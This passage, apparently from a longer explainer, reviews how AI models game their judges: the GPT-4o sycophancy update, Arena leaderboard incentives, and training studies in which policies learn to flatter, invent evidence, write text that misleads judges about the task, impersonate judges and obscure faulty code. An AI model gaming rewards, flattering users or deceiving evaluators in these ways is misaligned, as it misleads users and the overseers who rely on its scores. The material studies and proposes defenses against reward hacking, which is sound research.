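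LMArena announced in the same statement that it was updating its policies. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026. A developer can offer a model on the site shortly before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and decide which to release.

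*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized this private testing because a developer can try many variants and publish only the best score. Arena replied that the advantage is small, about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes come in. That answers the concern that a variant might win by luck, but a developer who chooses among 50 variants also selects for whatever voters consistently like. If voters like a cheerful tone, new votes will also favor the cheerful variant. Arena describes any gain larger than about 11 points as a substantial improvement in the model, which is true only if voters' preferences are the right measure of improvement.

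### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI collects its own votes from ChatGPT users, who can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

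In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become overly supportive and disingenuous as a result. On May 2, it published a more detailed and more cautious explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial separately. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

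OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, so adding one can weaken the influence of the others. Suppose a flattering answer scores half a point lower than a frank one on the primary signal but a full point higher on user feedback. The frank answer scores 0.2 points higher overall if the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback 0.2, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

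It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI knew that the update included this new signal and that the model had become more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the signal had helped cause the change. It called its explanation an "early assessment", and wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports a test in which OpenAI trained the same model without the new signal, so the first account states the cause more definitely than the published evidence supports.

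The reason the problem reached users is clearer. OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it because of those results.

That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well. Flattery may also affect ChatGPT users more than it affected the crowdworkers in the study of misconceptions, because ChatGPT users are rating answers about their own beliefs and plans.

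OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy. It also committed to holding back a release if the model's behavior has problems, even when user trials look good.

### The case for counting style

People who vote for a friendlier or better organized answer aren't necessarily making a mistake. As Arena wrote in July 2026, "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". A chatbot has to communicate, so good prose and formatting are part of doing its job well. Arena is more concerned that an attractive style will hide errors, and it recommends looking for those errors directly.

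Voters choose the answer they would rather receive, and by that criterion the argument is right that tone and layout count toward quality. A voter is also the best judge of whether a numbered list helped. But the same voter may not know whether the items on the list are true, and a confident tone can make an error harder to notice. A vote is therefore better evidence about clarity than about accuracy.

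A single vote is limited even as a measure of what users want. People seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o in a short trial, but OpenAI concluded that it had neglected how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Someone may enjoy encouragement and later regret the decision it led to. Tastes also differ, and OpenAI noted that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

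Arena has followed its own advice by adding an optional ranking that includes factual accuracy. Search agents have checked over 2 million claims from its battles, and about 87% of those in ordinary text conversations were true. In each battle, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins a second contest, on factual accuracy. An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one. The ranking weights these contests at 25% and human votes at 75%.

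Models that did well with voters were only slightly more likely to do well on factual accuracy. Most of the top models by human preference lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Measuring errors separates accuracy from popularity more directly than adjusting for length, which assumes that longer answers win because of their style. It still misses errors that a web search can't reveal, such as a bad inference from correct facts.

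### Votes as training data

The style adjustment has been Arena's default since May 2025, as Huang and colleagues note. Arena stopped applying it to its search ranking that August after noticing that style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began correcting two other biases in votes from ongoing conversations. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

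Since July 2026, Arena has also used a reward model to cast votes. Arena trained it on millions of human votes and uses it to give each new model a provisional score before enough people have voted. Arena tested it on models released after its training data ended and found a correlation above 0.98 between the reward model's ranking and the human one. Such close agreement means the reward model has learned what voters prefer, including any preference for length or tone, so it can't independently check whether those preferences are sound.

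In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, received the votes on it, and then had three more days to improve it. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten assistants gained ground relative to NVIDIA's own version of the model. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

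Some of that growth was probably useful, since 61 tokens is too short for many questions, and the adjustment had already allowed for a general preference for length. Benchmark results changed less. Six of the ten assistants improved, and the median gain was 2% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA's version. Gains in human ratings were not clearly related to gains on benchmarks (a correlation of −0.19).

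## Training a model against a judge

In most of the experiments so far, judges scored answers that already existed. During training, a policy generates answers, the judge scores them, and the training method makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Over hundreds of rounds, the policy has many chances to produce anything that raises the score, so a cue that changes only a few verdicts in a fixed test can end up in almost every answer.

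### How a small cue weight grows

What a policy learns depends on the weights in the judge's scoring rule, r = a × quality + b × cue, and on how easily the policy can change each feature. Take the more accurate of the two invented judges, with a = 2 and b = 0.2, and let quality be the share of answers that are correct. Suppose one round of training could either raise that share by half a percentage point or add 0.2 units of polish to every answer. The first change would raise the average score by 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, and the second would raise it by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The policy would therefore mostly learn polish, even though polish has only a tenth of the weight of quality.

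If polish does no harm, the policy reaches the maximum of 3 units and can then raise its score only by being correct more often. With this judge, one unit of polish raises the score as much as ten percentage points of correctness. But suppose each unit also lowers correctness by five points, perhaps because the policy uses its limited space for headings instead of checking its work. Three units then add 0.6 to the average score through polish and subtract 0.3 through lost correctness. The score rises by 0.3 while accuracy falls by 15 points, which is reward hacking.

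A common training method can magnify the cue further. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer becomes more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, four plain and four fully polished. The plain ones score 0 and the polished ones 0.6, so their advantages are −1 and +1. If the cue weight b were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the polished answers would score 0.06, but the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the weight. If b is 0.2 and one of the plain answers is correct, that answer scores 2 and gets an advantage of about 2.4, compared with about 0.1 for the polished wrong answers and −0.9 for the plain wrong ones. A small cue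 weight therefore matters most on questions where the model's answers are equally good or equally bad.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. As with human ratings, the noise tends to cancel out, but the bias pushes the policy in the same direction every round.

A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces by chance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with worthless answers that some judges mistake for correct solutions to mathematics problems. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its exposure. If a policy writes 256 answers per round, a trick that appears in 4% of them and works 20% of the time is rewarded about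 twice per round on average, while one that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded less than once.

In all 12 main training runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first adopted the trick with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, that trick was also the one the judge accepted most often. Every case involved hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group. When the researchers blocked the trick that had dominated an earlier run, another became dominant 10 or 20 training steps later.

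Lyu and colleagues planted these tricks in the policy's earlier training data because their small model almost never produced them by itself. When they didn't plant the tricks, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. Their results therefore better explain which flaw a policy will find first than how often policies find one.

### Judges with and without reasoning

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They trained models against the judges instead of having the judges score a fixed set of answers. Their gold-standard judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose scores from 0 to 9 stood in for true quality. They trained smaller judges, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some learned to output only a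 score. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then practiced matching its scores.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies against these judges. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, and both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their gold-standard scores fell sharply by the end. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model to limit reward hacking, but this didn't prevent the decline either.

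Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with both judges. Their gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. The table compares several judges. Their agreement with the gold-standard judge is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
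|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell sharply |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell sharply |
| Qwen3-8B, low effort (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, medium effort (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with low effort |
| Qwen3-8B, high effort (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Became very high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, high effort | 85.9 | Became very high |

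More reasoning improved both the judge's agreement and the policies' gold-standard scores. But agreement predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement in the table used a separate rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge, yet the policies trained against it still hacked it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement, but the policies trained against it got very high scores. Agreement measures performance on answers written beforehand by other models, which had not adapted to the judge.

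### What the high scores meant

Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. It earned its high scores by writing text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of its answer. The same tactic fooled the gold-standard judge, even though that judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative answers, and it kept working after the researchers added rules aimed at this particular behavior.

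It also worked on a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

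Writing more before each score protected the judges somewhat, but mainly against exploits that were easier to find. Policies took longer to get high scores from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one, and those trained against the high-effort judges needed hundreds of steps before their scores rose sharply. Given enough attempts, a policy still found an exploit that worked on a judge writing about a thousand tokens before each score.

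The gold-standard scores may overstate how much reasoning helped. The successful judges learned to reason by imitating the gold-standard judge, so they probably overrated the same answers it did. Consistent with this explanation, policies also hacked the judges that learned to reason without imitation, but those hacks did not work on the gold-standard judge. A high score from a related judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved.

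The Llama policy's text gave the judge false information about the task, and the judge reasoned from it to a high score. Thinking longer doesn't help if the judge never checks that information. A preference for headings or length works differently, because it only adds to an answer's score. In persuasion terms, this exploit is closer to a false argument than to a peripheral cue, and it resembles the plausible explanations that misled judges of images.

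Arena-Hard's results support the same conclusion. Like Chatbot Arena, the benchmark can adjust its scores for style. Without the adjustment, the second Llama policy beat the baseline more than 95% of the time. The scores of 90.8% and 86.2% include the adjustment, which removed only a small part of the policy's advantage.

### Wrong answers that people accept

A policy trained on human judgments could learn to mislead people in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on human ratings or on a reward model that imitates them. In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

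For the stories, the researchers trained two policies, one against a reward model based on people's assessments of such arguments and the other against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering judged answers about stories, with three minutes per answer and the story in front of them. Ten students who knew Python judged programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows how their verdicts changed after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

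| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, assessments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, though the number of correct answers barely changed. In one condition, their verdicts became less accurate than guessing. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for stories both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Like the Nijmegen students, they were motivated but still missed flaws that were hard to find.

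The policies learned to make errors harder to find. Their arguments about the stories became more consistent and used more believable invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. When policies trained on the true answers were wrong, they misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

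But the story experiment had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never received the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The policy received only the beginning of each story during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left 86% to 88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question, so the policy had little to learn from them except how to sound convincing.

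Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. When they used the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason first and gave both models the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the reward hacking.

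They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited on purpose, because human evaluators often can't check a whole document. That is a reasonable situation to study, but the original paper didn't mention the limit. The experiment is therefore good evidence about judges that lack the means to check an answer, but weaker evidence about ordinary training on human feedback.

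### Fluent mistakes in school mathematics

Policies can also learn to mislead judges that have everything they need to find an error. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against judges that saw each problem and solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how a half-billion-parameter policy changed over 150 steps with three of these judges.

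| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. As a control, Wang trained the same policies on the true answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points, so the judges were at least part of the reason it made so little progress when trained against them. The 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain even with the true answers, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them. However, its accuracy fell sharply under weak judges, which is evidence against those judges.

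The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one wrong solution in which every step was right until the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The solution used no trick or unusual formatting. The judge only had to check one sum, but it gave its verdict without written reasoning, so it had little chance to do the arithmetic.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations). Wang also considered whether the difference in ability between judge and policy matters more than the judge's own ability, but 12 combinations were too few to tell.

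### Meeting the rubric

Rubrics are meant to direct a judge toward substance by listing what a good answer should contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The two judges were GPT-4o mini, a weak model, and gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

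Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge newly accepted as met were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't increase. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion or one that discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

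Better judging solved only part of the problem. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training made the policy's answers 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. A policy could therefore score higher by mentioning more, and its answers became longer and included more false claims. The number of points covered worked as a cue, much like the number of arguments in the persuasion experiments. Lukassen and colleagues found that some judges released in 2026 also penalize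 padding, so length may account for part of the preference for the original model. The researchers trained only one policy for each combination of judge and subject, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

### Training methods that reduced the problem

Using gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o mini as the judge cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Developers can also stop training before quality declines, if they can tell when to stop. The weak judge's scores did not show when, because they kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked.

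Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a better judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are for the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the policy is still learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer can use this signal to tell when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

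Other methods change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at every step so the policy can't keep optimizing for the same list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

A more ambitious method gives the judge an argument against each answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and scored higher when the judge rejected the solution.

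Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for many more steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain from the critic is modest. The lasting accuracy is more useful, because developers who need an AI judge usually don't have the true answers they would need to decide when to stop training.

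In ordinary training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters were fixed, so the change must have come from the solutions it was reading. By then, nearly all of these contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and many used authoritative language. Developers therefore don't fully control how closely a judge examines answers, because a policy can learn to write answers that receive less scrutiny.

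A critic probably helps by showing the judge where to look, as quotations did for the human fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues also tested a judge that had no hidden reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its visible evaluation. A critic helped this judge too, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped further. However, both sides used bold text and capital letters, and the critic often invented quotations.

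Two simpler changes made training worse. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking, and requiring numbered steps lowered the policy's peak accuracy.

Debate also rewards the critic for exploiting the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge preferred longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.
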